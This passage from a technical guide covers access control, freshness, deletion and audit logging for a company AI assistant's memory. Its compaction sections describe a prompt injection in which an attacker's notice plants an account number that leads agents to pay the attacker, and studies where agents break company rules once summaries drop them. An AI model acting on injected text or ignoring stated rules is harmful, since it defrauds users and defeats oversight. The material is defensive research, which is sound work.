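where V is the set of viewers and Aud(m) the note's audience. Every viewer must belong to the audience, and a single outsider keeps the note out of the context window.

The original design is for a personal agent with one owner, who takes part in every conversation and belongs to every audience. Nobody at Ana's company should see everything, so this example leaves the owner out.

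| Note | Audience | Ben alone | Ana and Ben | Ben and Cara | All three | Unknown viewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance may withdraw Calder's credit | Ben | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Calder wants a two-year contract | Ana, Ben | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| The contract needs a clause on late payment | Ben, Cara | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Calder's buyer is away until 20 October | Ana, Ben, Cara | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
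| The company's standard contract terms | Everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Notes available** | | **5** | **3** | **3** | **2** | **1** |

In Wednesday's group chat, the assistant therefore gets only the last two notes and can't mention the credit problem. If Ana later asks about Calder on her own, she gets the note from the group chat, because she was there. A separate memory for each conversation would have hidden it from her.

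Ben can also approve a wider audience for one note. If he wants Cara to know about the credit problem, the harness adds {Ben, Cara} as a second audience. It tests each audience separately and never merges them. Even if he also approves {Ana, Ben}, the note stays out of a conversation with all three until he approves that group. This is strict, but it prevents the harness from combining separate approvals into one that Ben never gave.

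### Notes made from other notes

Suppose the assistant combines two notes into a summary: Calder wants a two-year contract, and the contract needs a clause on late payment. If everyone who could read either note could read the summary, Ana would learn about the clause and Cara about the two years. The summary's audience is therefore the intersection of its sources' audiences:

{Ana, Ben} ∩ {Ben, Cara} = {Ben}

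When the facts make sense separately, the harness can instead keep one summary for each audience, so that each fact remains useful to more readers. A conclusion that depends on both facts must be limited to readers who are allowed to see both. If the harness doesn't have a complete record of a summary's sources, it doesn't use the summary.

Approving an extra audience for a source does not give that audience access to summaries of it. Otherwise, Cara could still read about the credit problem in a summary after Ben withdrew his approval to share the original note.

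In all eight small test cases, the intersection rule kept the combined note available to people entitled to it, while a ban on combining notes with different audiences did so in none. Without an owner, an intersection can be empty. For example, a summary of one of Ana's private notes and one of Ben's would have no permitted reader, so the company's harness should discard it.

### When the viewers are unknown

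Sometimes the harness can't identify everyone present, such as when a guest joins through a meeting link or two contacts share a phone number. It then allows only public notes into the conversation, because anyone could be watching. It also doesn't save new notes from that conversation, because it can't determine who should be allowed to read them.

An experiment in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* compared four policies when identity records were missing, outdated, forged or otherwise faulty. The results cover the period before anyone had corrected the records.

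| Policy | Forbidden notes exposed | Permitted notes lost |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on as normal | 11 of 13 | 1 of 43 |
| Use public notes only | 0 of 13 | 15 of 43 |
| Hold new notes until someone confirms the identities | 0 of 13 | 27 of 43 |
| Let only the owner read new notes until then | 0 of 13 | 11 of 43 |

All three cautious policies prevented exposure, but they also withheld between a quarter and nearly two-thirds of the notes that people were entitled to see. The counts come from a small set of constructed cases, so they don't predict how often this would happen at a real company, but they do suggest that reliable identity records are worth maintaining.

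The rule also depends on those records being right. If the messaging service records Cara as Ana, the harness will apply the rule to the wrong person. In group channels, new members can often scroll back through old messages. Where they can, the company should count everyone who is allowed to join as a viewer, not only the people present on Wednesday.

### What the simulation found

In the 10,000-history simulation described earlier, the two versions of the audience-bound system assembled 200,000 contexts without including a forbidden note. This result follows from the rule, so it mostly confirms that the software applies the rule correctly.

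Giving each conversation its own memory lowered recall. Returning 20 results instead of five raised recall only from 74% to 75%, because the missing notes were in other conversations' memories.

The simulation also shows why testers should inspect the context window as well as the answers. Without a permission check, most contexts contained a forbidden note, but only 7 of 9,984 answers gave a fact about the wrong participant. A tester who looked only for such mix-ups would have missed nearly all of the exposure.

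A version built into an existing agent gave 210 answers across 42 scenarios, and an AI reviewer marked 195 as correct. In the other 15, the agent wrongly declined to answer, so it had trouble recalling notes it was allowed to use. All 15 came from three scenarios, which involved an approved wider audience, an intersection and overlapping audiences. One independent author did the research and relied heavily on AI tools to write the code and judge the answers, so someone else needs to replicate it.

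### Memory shrinks as people join

Adding a viewer can never add notes to the context window, and it often removes some. Suppose the memory holds 1,000 notes about Calder and each employee may read 60% of them, independently of what colleagues may read. With n viewers, the assistant can use on average

1,000 × 0.6ⁿ

notes, which is 600 for one person, 216 for three, 78 for five and 6 for ten. Real colleagues' permissions overlap much more than this. Five salespeople with identical permissions would still have 600 notes between them. The loss is greatest in meetings between departments, which may be where a shared memory would help most.

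The assistant can recover some of that value by answering the group from the common notes and sending Ben a private message about the credit problem. Ben can then decide whether to raise it. The harness has to produce the two messages in separate model calls, because the warning could end up in the group's answer if one call contained both sets of notes.

Staff changes are harder to handle. A new colleague who takes over Ana's customers wasn't present for any of her conversations, so someone would have to approve a wider audience for each note he needs.

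### Permissions that follow people's jobs

*Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025), a design by researchers at the consultancy Accenture, handles such changes better. It keeps two lists of permissions, represented as graphs. One records which users may use which agents, and the other records which agents may use which resources, such as databases. Both can change at any time.

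Each note permanently records who contributed it, when, which agents helped to produce it, and which resources they used. When agent a serves user u at time t, it may read note m if

A(m) ⊆ A(u, t) and R(m) ⊆ R(a, t)

Here A(m) is the set of agents that produced the note, and R(m) is the set of resources they used. A(u, t) is the set of agents the user may now use, and R(a, t) is the set of resources the current agent may now use.

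Suppose Ana's company has a sales agent and a finance agent, and the finance agent uses the margin accounts to write a note for Ben. Ana can't use the finance agent, so she can't get the note. If she moves to finance in November and gains access to that agent, she can get the note immediately, without anyone editing its label. She loses access to the note if she moves back.

This test doesn't protect Ben's remark about credit. If he told the sales agent, and the agent looked nothing up, then A(m) contains only the sales agent and R(m) is empty, so Ana passes both conditions. Dividing memory into a shared tier and a private tier for each user protects the remark instead.

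In the published system, a language model writes the notes for both tiers. For the shared tier, it is instructed to extract "generally applicable knowledge" and remove details about individual users. A warning about a customer's credit could easily seem generally useful, so the model in effect judges whether Ben spoke in confidence. Rezazadeh and colleagues acknowledge that model errors can occasionally break the policy.

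They ran three experiments with simulated users:

- **Everyone may use everything.** Five users put questions about news articles to six agents. When half of the questions were common to all users, shared memory cut calls to databases and other resources by up to 61%. Average accuracy stayed above 0.90, slightly better than with separate memories.
- **Different roles have different permissions.** Four users worked on 200 invented business projects. Partial sharing again reduced the number of calls, but the questions had no correct answers, so nobody measured accuracy.
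- **Permissions change over time.** Accuracy rose as users gained access and fell as they lost it. The log showed no calls to an agent or resource without permission.

Sharing memory produced the 61% saving when there were no restrictions to enforce. The third experiment comes closest to testing the access rules, but its log records only calls and not the contents of notes, so readers can't tell from it whether a fact from one user's private conversation reached another user through the shared tier.

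### Keeping customers apart

*Governed Memory* (Taheri, 2026) describes another way to separate notes, used in a commercial system run by Taheri's employer, Personize.ai. Each note carries the identifier of a client organisation, and a search covers only that organisation's notes. Engineers call this tenant isolation, because the clients (tenants) share the same software. Within an organisation, the search can be limited further to one customer, using a key such as an email address or record number.

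Taheri tested the customer filter on 100 invented customers with similar names, industries and deal sizes. An automated check flagged 104 of 3,800 search results as possible leaks, but all 104 were false alarms caused by shared names. No note about one customer appeared in a search for another. This result is expected because the filter matches keys exactly before the search ranks anything. The vendor ran the test itself.

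The filter selects notes by the customer they are about, regardless of who is reading them. If Ana searches for notes on Calder, she gets all of them, including Ben's warning. The published record format has fields for the organisation and the customer but none for permitted readers. The filter works well for preventing the assistant from quoting Calder's terms to another customer, but it doesn't stop colleagues from seeing each other's confidential notes.

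### One store or several

Du writes that multi-agent systems usually either share all memory, which leaks private information, or give each agent its own store, which prevents agents from learning from one another. As a compromise, he suggests giving each note an access control list (ACL). He calls this idea unexplored, but Rezazadeh and colleagues had already proposed something similar.

A single labelled store is more useful than separate ones, but every route into it has to check the labels. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, by Margalit and colleagues, reports a bug in one such service that let requests for a note by its identifier bypass some access limits. With separate stores, a similar bug exposes only what is in one store. The company that sells the assistant should therefore keep each client's notes in a separate store, since clients have no reason to share them. Ana's company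 could do the same for legal investigations and use one labelled store for ordinary work.

There still has to be a way to decide which notes to share. In *AIM* (2026), a model classifies each memory as private or shared, and the index enforces the result. The paper found no existing benchmark for that classification, so a company would have to test it with examples such as Ben's remark. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) adds that users should consent before a system shares what it learned from them, and should be able to inspect and delete it. It also cautions that low leakage in its tests doesn't justify shared memory without access control.

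Access rules that check one request at a time can also fail across sessions, because memory can combine information that no single request would have revealed.

Separate memory stores keep one agent from reading another's information only if the agents have nowhere else to exchange text. Suppose a sales agent and a finance agent have separate memories but share a project folder. If the finance agent saves its working notes there, the sales agent can read about Calder's credit despite the limits on the two memories. The folder works as shared memory, but with no rules on which agent may read which note. A ticket queue or log that both agents can read and write carries the same risk, so it belongs in the company's inventory of routes.

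### How well models keep remembered facts private

The company might not need audience labels if it could trust models not to disclose remembered facts in the wrong setting. Several benchmarks test whether models withhold such facts, mostly using contextual integrity to define which disclosures are wrong.

The CIMemories benchmark (2025) gives a model a store of facts about a user and a task, such as applying for a bank loan. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), each fact is labelled by whether it belongs in that task. Medical history, for example, doesn't belong in a loan application. CIMemories reports that violations accumulate as the model completes more tasks, so a low rate per task can still expose a lot over a year. *Privacy Collapse* reports that fine-tuning a model to be more helpful can weaken its judgement about which memories to share, so a company should repeat its privacy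 tests after fine-tuning its assistant.

Those tests involve one user's memories. *PiSAs* (2026) extends the idea to a team that shares a system of agents, where one user's information can reach another through memory as well as conversation. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for privacy risks that build up across sessions.

*GateMem* (2026) has the most detailed results on shared memory. It uses 91 long conversations written for the study, in medical, office, education and household settings, with about 13 people in each. It then asks the model questions on behalf of different participants, telling it who is asking and what the access policy is. The table gives results for GPT-5.4 with three kinds of memory. In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of permitted questions the model answered correctly, and the second is the percentage of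 access tests it failed.

| Setting | Full history in the window | Ordinary search | Search with access information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 91.4 / 10.4 | 64.8 / 25.0 | 37.1 / 10.9 |
| Office | 89.6 / 33.9 | 74.0 / 29.8 | 76.0 / 19.9 |
| Education | 85.6 / 12.8 | 32.8 / 12.8 | 22.2 / 9.4 |
| Household | 73.4 / 16.8 | 51.1 / 19.0 | 39.1 / 14.7 |

Given the full history and the policy, GPT-5.4 still failed a third of the access tests in the office conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a much smaller model, failed 69.0%. Some of these failures may not be leaks, because the score also counts cases where the model answered normally when it should have refused or redacted. Newer models may do better, but a company would need a failure rate close to zero before relying on the model alone.

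Adding access information to the search reduced failures in every setting compared with ordinary search, but it usually reduced correct answers too. In education, most of the drop in correct answers came from the search itself rather than the access rules, since ordinary search had already cut them from 85.6% to 32.8%. Failure rates of 9% to 20% remained, which shows that giving a system access information is not the same as keeping forbidden text out of the context window.

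A refusal can also reveal private information. In one medical test, a patient's relative asked whether a chart was for dermatology or for a sexually transmitted infection. One memory system marked its reply as redacted but still named the type of chart. In the medical tests with GPT-4o-mini, indirect questions like this one often succeeded where a direct request would not.

GateMem can't measure how well audience-bound memory works, because none of its 2,218 test questions comes with a definitive list of permitted readers. Its rules depend on people's roles and the type of information. A relative may know the time of an appointment but not the lab results, and a pharmacist may need the current medication list even if they weren't present when the doctor changed it. For Ana's company, a sensible default is to let only the people who were present read remarks such as Ben's. For records that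 people need to do their jobs, the data owner should set the audience by role.

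## Set when the agent must read, recheck and forget

A permission check's result applies only to the moment it runs. Ana can lose access to a folder in the middle of a session, Calder Foods can move to another discount tier, and Calder's buyer can ask the company to delete what it holds about him. Each rule must therefore specify when the harness applies it.

| Moment | What the harness does | For the Calder renewal |
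|---|---|---|
| The task starts | Works out which documents are within reach and loads what every such task needs | The 600 documents and a short list of rules |
| The agent retrieves text | Checks the text and its sources against current permissions | Contracts, emails, notes |
| The agent is about to act | Confirms that it has read the required text, and rechecks remembered facts | The discount policy, Calder's tier |
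| The harness compacts the context | Carries the rules over unchanged | "Ask finance before offering longer payment terms" |
| Someone's access ends | Closes every copy to that person | Ana leaves the sales department |
| Someone requests deletion | Removes the item and what came from it, for everybody | The buyer's request |

### Push, fetch or block

A company that wants its agent to read the discount policy can load the policy into every session, let the agent fetch it, or set a checkpoint where the harness stops the agent until it has received the policy. Most of the evidence on the first two methods comes from programming. Many software projects keep a context file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads at the start of each session.

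In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) built 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such a file. They tested four models with the developers' file, with an agent-generated file, and with no file. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could be due to chance (p = 0.21), and raised costs by up to 19%. An earlier version of the paper reported a 4% gain in success. Generated files lowered success slightly, which could also be due to chance, and raised costs by 20% on an older benchmark and 23% on the new tasks.

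The agents did follow the files. They used a package-installing tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Many files also described the project's layout, but these overviews didn't help agents reach the relevant code sooner. Loading text is thus a fairly good way to change how an agent works, but it helps little when the agent can find the information itself.

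*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared agents given no context file, a file loaded by the harness, and a set of pages they could fetch. Over 288 runs, Claude Code passed 53.3%, 55.6% and 55.6% of the time, in that order, and Codex passed 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9%. With at most 17 tasks per agent, the study would have detected even a 30-point difference only 57% of the time, so it can't rule out a useful effect. More informatively, its inspection of near misses found that the agents had failed at design and precise coding, which no context file would have fixed. In one project, though, the file warned that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the suite 3.67 times per run without the warning, 2.44 times when the harness loaded it and 1.67 times when the agent could fetch it.

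Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* reports a far larger effect. Vercel, which develops the website framework Next.js, tested agents on Next.js features that were too new to be in the models' training data.

| What the agent had | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| No documentation | 53% |
| Documentation it could fetch | 53% |
| The same, with an instruction to fetch it | 79% |
| An index of the documentation, loaded every time | 100% |

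In Vercel's tests, the agent with optional documentation never opened it in 56% of cases. An instruction to use it raised use above 95%, but results depended on the wording. Agents told that they must open the documentation first tended to copy its patterns and overlook the project they were working on. They did better when told to look at the project first. Vercel doesn't state the number of tests, but all its published pass rates fit a suite of 19, in which case the difference between 79% and 100% is four tests. Vercel was also testing its own product, on tests chosen to need the documentation.

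That choice probably explains most of the disagreement. The agents in the first two studies could find nearly everything they needed in the code, but Vercel's agents lacked a fact they could neither infer nor remember.

### When a forced read is worth it

The discount policy resembles Vercel's case because no model learned it in training, it changes every year, and last year's version looks just like the current one. The staff handbook is closer to the project overviews, so the company can leave it for the agent to fetch.

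Suppose the policy is 3,000 tokens long and that 40 of 200 sessions end in a quote. Loading it every time uses at least 600,000 tokens. If the agent may fetch it, and skips it as often as Vercel's agents skipped their documentation, about 22 of the 40 quotes go out without it. A checkpoint uses 120,000 tokens and no quote goes out without the policy. For Ana's assistant it would work as follows:

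1. The agent calls the tool that creates a quote.
2. The harness looks in its log for the current version of the policy, delivered in full during this session and since the last compaction.
3. If the policy is missing, the harness refuses the call, adds the policy to the context window and lets the agent try again.
4. The harness compares the discount with the policy's maximum for Calder's tier.

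None of the three studies tested a checkpoint, so the argument for using one is based on how it works. A checkpoint also fits Vercel's finding about wording, because the agent can look at the customer's file first but still can't finish without reading the policy.

The fourth step is there because a checkpoint proves only that the model received the text, and the model can still misread it. A checkpoint also needs an action to block, and there is none if Ana asks in the chat what she can offer and the assistant types "12%" without calling a tool. To cover that case, the company could load the policy in every session that opens a customer's file, or have the harness hold back answers that contain a percentage. Both are cruder than a block on the quote tool, and the second will stop many harmless answers.

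### The gap between checking and using

Suppose the harness confirms at 9:58 that Ana may read a contract and adds the contract to the context window. She loses access at 10:00, and at 10:05 the agent uses the contract to draft an email. The check was correct at 9:58 but out of date by 10:05. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* narrows the gap to a single model call. Just before each call, the harness takes one snapshot of all permissions and checks the whole context against it. A permission change made during a call applies from the next one, and a retry counts as a new call. The check needs to cover text from earlier in the conversation, because the harness resends it with every call. If the harness checks only new search results, the contract stays in Ana's context window until she closes the session.

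### Facts that were true when the agent saved them

A note can go out of date while everyone's permissions stay the same. Microsoft's *Remember, Retrieve, Revalidate-or Forget?* describes an assistant that remembers how a manager likes summaries laid out and that she said the Atlas project will finish on 15 December. The date in the project system later changes to 18 November, but the assistant still answers "15 December" in her preferred layout.

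The layout belongs in memory, because the manager is the authority on her own preferences. The assistant should look up the date in the project system, which is the authoritative source for it. In Microsoft's design, the agent only signals that it needs a current value. A policy layer sets how fresh the value must be, the memory service checks the note's age or version, and the project system supplies the date. If the project system is down, the assistant may show the remembered date only where the policy allows it, along with its source and time.

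Models are bad at noticing when a later email contradicts an old note, so leaving this to the model is unreliable. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a later event implicitly invalidates a memory, and the best model tested scored 55.2%.

An expiry date is a simpler safeguard, and its length should depend on how often the fact changes. If changes come at random, once every D days on average, the chance that a note is out of date after t days is

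1 − e^(−t/D)

To keep that chance below 5%, the note has to expire after 0.051 × D days. If a customer's discount tier changes every two years, a note of it expires after 37 days. A note of a price that changes monthly expires after a day and a half, so it is easier to look the price up every time.

Even if the assistant looks up a record just before a binding action, the record can change before the action goes through. For example, the assistant can read Calder's tier as A, and someone in finance can change it before the quote goes out. To avoid sending an outdated quote, the assistant submits it with the version number of the record it read, and the sales system rejects the quote if the record has a newer version.

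### What a summary leaves out

When a session nears the context window limit, most harnesses have a model summarise the work so far, then discard the original conversation and continue from the summary. The agent can reread files afterwards, but an instruction Ana typed an hour earlier, such as "ask finance before offering longer payment terms", may have existed only in the discarded conversation.

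*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) counted the rules lost when agents' context was summarised. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the summarising prompt included an instruction to keep constraints. GPT-5.3-Codex lost 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.51.

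They also examined 269 instructions from 44 real programming sessions. The summaries lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without the prohibitions. For two of the models, more frequent compaction hardly changed task scores, so a company that measures only finished work wouldn't notice the loss.

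An agent can lose a rule without breaking it, and in these runs the cheating had begun before the first compaction. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested directly whether losing a rule leads agents to break it. Each session stated a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, then filled up with routine work and ended with a request that broke the rule. Across seven models, no agent complied with the request while the rule was in view, but 30% did after one compaction. The rate was zero when the compacted summary kept the rule and 38% when it didn't.

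The rate of violations depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke company rules 7% of the time with its own summaries and 53% of the time with summaries by DeepSeek's model. Compaction raised violations of company rules by 50 percentage points, but by only 6 points for prohibitions that models observe anyway, such as the one against disclosing a social security number. The 30% figure probably overstates the rate in an ordinary product, because Chen forced the summaries to be very short. As summaries lengthened from 15 words to 300, violations fell from 28% to 7%.

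Chen's remedy is to keep the rules out of the summary and have the harness insert them unchanged after every compaction. That took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero in all seven models. Ana's company should do this with its own rules and with any prohibition a user adds during a session. Reinserting the rules matters less for limits on reading, since the harness enforces those whether or not the model remembers them.

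### When the summary speaks for the user

Compaction can also add a permission. Some systems derive an agent's permissions from the user's request. One of them, Progent, has a model read the latest user message and list the tool calls the request justifies, and ordinary software blocks all others. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, a November 2026 study, examines what happens to this list after compaction.

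Claude Code and Codex insert the summary into the conversation as a user message, and did so in all 1,108 automatic compactions the researchers recorded. Progent then reads the summary as if the user had written it, although it also contains material from documents, emails and web pages.

In one test, a user gave the agent her landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. An attacker had written the notice and included a different account number as an ordinary detail. After compaction summarized the conversation, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Permissions derived from the user's own messages never allowed a payment to the attacker's account, but permissions derived from the summary allowed it in 91% of cases when one model wrote them and 59% when another did.

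A more careful summariser doesn't solve this. Recent models flagged planted instructions in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details, but they rarely flagged a plain account number, because genuine notices contain those too. The study proves a general limit for any system that sees only text and not who wrote it:

P(allow genuine) − P(allow forged) ≤ d

Here d measures how far apart genuine and forged records are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (never alike). If forgeries exactly copy the format of real notices, d is 0, and the system will allow both equally often.

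Fixing the permissions at the first request would keep the summary from influencing them, but the agent completed only 7 of 60 second tasks this way, compared with 41 of 60 when Progent wrote a new list for each request. The study proposes a gate that separates what the agent reads from what the permission system reads. The harness cryptographically tags each user message on arrival and keeps it word for word through compaction. Before deriving permissions, the gate verifies that the messages are genuine, complete and in order. If any check fails, the agent is not allowed to act. Otherwise, it continues from the summary as before.

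The researchers compared several arrangements on the same 40 attacked sessions.

| Permissions come from | The agent reads | Attacks completed | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The summary | The summary, as a user message | 7 | 9 |
| Only the newest message | The summary, as a tool result | 0 | 18 |
| The gate | The summary, as a user message | 0 | 13 |
| The gate | The summary, as a tool result | 0 | 19 |
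| The gate | Only the user's messages | 1 | 26 |
| A filter that drops messages marked as summaries | Only the user's messages | 2 | 25 |
| The user's request, with no compaction | The full conversation | 2 | 27 |

Labelling the summary as a tool result did nearly as well as the gate here. It fails when the newest message is "pay this month's rent", because the account number was in an earlier message, so the permissions don't restrict who gets paid. The filter, which follows a rule that OpenAI uses in Codex, matched the gate as long as the conversation stayed inside one program. When the harness reloaded the conversation from a file that the agent could edit, forged records got past the filter but not the gate. A company that stores users' messages where the agent can't write can therefore use the simpler filter.

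Systems that take their authority from somewhere other than the latest message did better from the start. CaMeL, which attaches permissions to individual values, let through 3 of 36 attacks after compaction. When DRIFT cleaned the text before it reached the summariser, permissions grew in only 1 of 20 sessions. Spotlighting, which puts markers around tool output to flag it as untrusted, let through 34 of 64 attacks when the summary was a user message and 5 of 64 when it was a marked tool result.

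The main experiments used fairly old models for the agent and the permissions, and nobody has yet built the gate into a commercial harness. Ana's assistant is less exposed than these agents because its harness gets both her permissions and the assistant's from the login service, which compaction doesn't affect. The task limit is also safe, unless a model infers the task from the conversation, because a summary can then widen the limit.

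### Ana loses access at 10:00

On Monday, the assistant reads a contract in Calder's folder and saves a note for Ana: "Calder would accept 11% for two years". The note has no expiry date. On Tuesday at 10:00, Ana moves to marketing and loses access to the folder. The search index copies permissions daily at 02:00.

| Where the text is | When it closes to Ana | Time open after 10:00 |
|---|---|---|
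| The contract itself, if the store checks every read | Tuesday, 10:00 | None |
| Order records, through 15-minute credentials issued at 9:58 | Tuesday, 10:13 | 13 minutes |
| The search index | Wednesday, 02:00 | 16 hours |
| Copies in the sandbox of a week-long task, rechecked daily at 09:00 | Wednesday, 09:00 | 23 hours |
| A session that was already open | When the session ends | As long as she leaves it open |
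| Monday's note | Never | No limit |

If the index copies permissions once a day, a withdrawn permission stays in effect there for 12 hours on average and 24 at most. If the company withdraws 50 permissions a day, about 25 are still in effect at any moment. Copying every hour would reduce that to about one. This would not affect the note, which is not linked to the contract's ACL.

A link from the note to its sources provides that connection. Each time the harness retrieves note m for person p at time t, it applies the rule

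p may read m at t only if p may read every source of m at t

and follows the links back through any notes that the note itself came from. At 10:00 the contract closes to Ana, and the note closes with it at the next model call. Ben, who can still open the contract, keeps the note.

*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* also excludes a note if any of its sources has been revoked, quarantined or replaced by a newer version. Its rule against using notes with an incomplete record of sources would immediately hide every note written before the company began linking notes to their sources. A gentler transition is to have the old notes expire after 30 days and rebuild the useful ones from their source documents.

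The rule withholds more than it must. If a note combines the contract with a price list that marketing may read, Ana also loses access to the part about prices, unless the harness keeps a separate note for each audience. Neither the rule nor separate notes affect what Ana remembers or has already emailed.

### Deleting everything that came from a message

Deleting a note should remove it for everyone, whereas revoking access only stops one person from reading it. Suppose Calder's buyer asks the company to erase what it holds about him, including an email explaining why he would be away until 20 October. The assistant has since written a note of his absence, a summary of that week and an entry in Calder's profile.

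Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain cases, such as when the company no longer needs the data for its original purpose. Article 4 defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A summary that still describes the buyer's absence fits that definition, although neither article mentions agents' notes. On a plain reading, then, the company must erase the summary as well as the email when the right applies. There are exceptions, for instance where another law requires the company to keep a record. Only people have this right, so Calder Foods couldn't use it to erase a note about late payments.

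Memory software often deletes less than this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that most systems either rank old memories lower over time, where the right query can still find them, or delete the item the user sees but keep its summaries and embeddings. For *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) read the code of mem0, a widely used memory layer, and found that deleting a memory writes its old text into a history table. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) proposes a stricter definition, in which deleting a message also deletes every later message derived from it. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) calls it an open question how reliably any system does this.

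Ameur and colleagues enforce the stricter definition with encryption. Their system, Linera, gives each original message its own key and computes the key of each derived note from the keys of all the texts in the context window when the model wrote it. Destroying the key of the buyer's email makes the note, the summary and the profile entry unreadable at once, including old copies in backups. The software doesn't have to find them first.

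Researchers tested Linera on ten long conversations containing 71 secrets. They deleted the messages with the secrets, then gave an attacker every file and all current keys. After ordinary deletion, the attacker recovered 70 of the 71 secrets. When each item had an unrelated key, the attacker still recovered 67, because the secrets survived in notes. With Linera, the attacker recovered none. The largest model that wrote the notes had 7 billion parameters, and larger models may copy more secrets into the notes or fewer, but Linera's result depends on the keys, not the model.

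The drawback is that Linera also destroys notes that have nothing to do with the deleted message, if the message was in the window when the model wrote them. If users delete a share p of all messages at random, a note written from f messages survives with probability of about

(1 − p)^f

If 1% of messages are deleted, a note written from four messages should survive 96% of the time, and one written from 130 messages only 27% of the time. Measured results were similar. Deleting 1% of messages destroyed 3.8% of notes when the model wrote from four messages at a time, and 73.0% when it summarised whole sessions along with earlier summaries. Writing from small windows also produced better answers. After a deletion, the harness can have the model rewrite the lost notes from the remaining messages, which takes one model call for each affected session or window.

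Ana's company can get part of this benefit without new encryption. The links used to block Ana's access to notes also connect the buyer's email to everything derived from it, so the harness can delete those items and rewrite what it still needs. Microsoft recommends verifying such deletions, repeating any that fail and then alerting a person. However, until the company's backups expire, anyone who steals one can still read the old notes.

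Neither method finds the same fact in an unrelated place. If Ana mentioned the buyer's absence in her own email, that email isn't derived from his, and somebody has to search for it by name. The company also can't take back what the assistant has already sent to other people, or remove what a model learned if the company fine-tuned it on the correspondence.

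## Record and test what reached the agent

Suppose Calder's buyer quotes the company's margin on his account during the renewal talks, and the head of finance wants to know whether Ana got the figure from the assistant. To find out, the company needs a log of the text that entered the context window and the reason the software allowed it, because the access rules show only what should have happened. It also needs tests, because a log can reveal a leak only after it has occurred.

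### One complete log entry

*Context Engineering for Commercial Agent Systems*, a practitioner's guide, says the log should show, for example, what the agent knew when it made a decision and which version of the policy applied. Its sample entry for a retrieval gives the time, run, client organisation, user, item, number of candidates and policy version, but not the decision or whether the item reached the model. The invented entry below includes both. It records the assistant opening the email that moved Calder to tier A.

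| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 6 October 2026, 14:22:07 |
| Session and model call | Session 8841, call 6 |
| User | Ana, employee 417, from the login service |
| Agent | Sales assistant, version 3.2, under its own identity |
| Task | Calder Foods renewal |
| Route and request | Direct read of /old-names/calder/2026-06-11.eml |
| Item and version | Document 55102, version 1 |
| Fingerprint of the text | 9c1e…07 |
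| Sources, for notes and summaries | None (original document) |
| Rule applied | User, agent and task must all permit the read; policy version 41 |
| Who granted access | Head of sales, for the folder, on 3 March; Ana, for this task, at 14:21 |
| Permissions checked | 14:22:07, against the document store |
| Decision | Allowed |
| Entered the context | Yes, in full, 612 tokens, from call 6 until compaction after call 9 |
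| Writer | Harness; the document store logged the same read as entry 90213 |

The rule explains why the software allowed the read, and the grants show who was responsible. Without the policy version, an investigator might judge an October read by a rule that the company adopted in December.

A fingerprint is a short code computed from a passage's text, and it changes if the text does. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends logging the fingerprint of each retrieved passage, along with its rank, source, author and freshness. An investigator can then tell whether somebody altered a document and spot one that keeps turning up in unrelated sessions because an attacker planted it.

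Refused requests need entries too. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a rule blocked fifty attempts to open payroll or never had to block any.

### Recording at the model call

In the inventory for Ana's team, a log of search calls would have missed 86% of the text, and a log of all tool calls would still have missed the preloaded files and notes.

Shell commands need their own monitoring. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes separate interceptors for MCP tools, shell commands and the file system. After the session, a program compares their records with the agent's own account. But a file watcher can overstate what the model received. If a text search opens 600 files and prints three matching lines, the watcher records all 600 files even though the model receives only those three lines. The paper's design therefore logs which passages entered the context window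 rather than everything the agent could have queried.

The harness can do this for every route if it keeps recording the complete input to each model call, as it did for the inventory, and labels each piece with its source. Any text without a known source should trigger an alert, since it probably came through a route missing from the inventory.

### Who writes the log

The harness usually writes the log of its own behaviour. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and the other three kept only a log that the software itself wrote and added to. A framework could easily add a hash chain, in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the previous one, so that later edits become visible. Dai and colleagues added one to a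 harness, then made the harness omit a model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs. It can show that nobody changed an entry after the harness wrote it, but not that the entries are true or that none are missing.

Records can also have gaps without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply without recording it or the rejection. This and a similar fault left gaps in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5.

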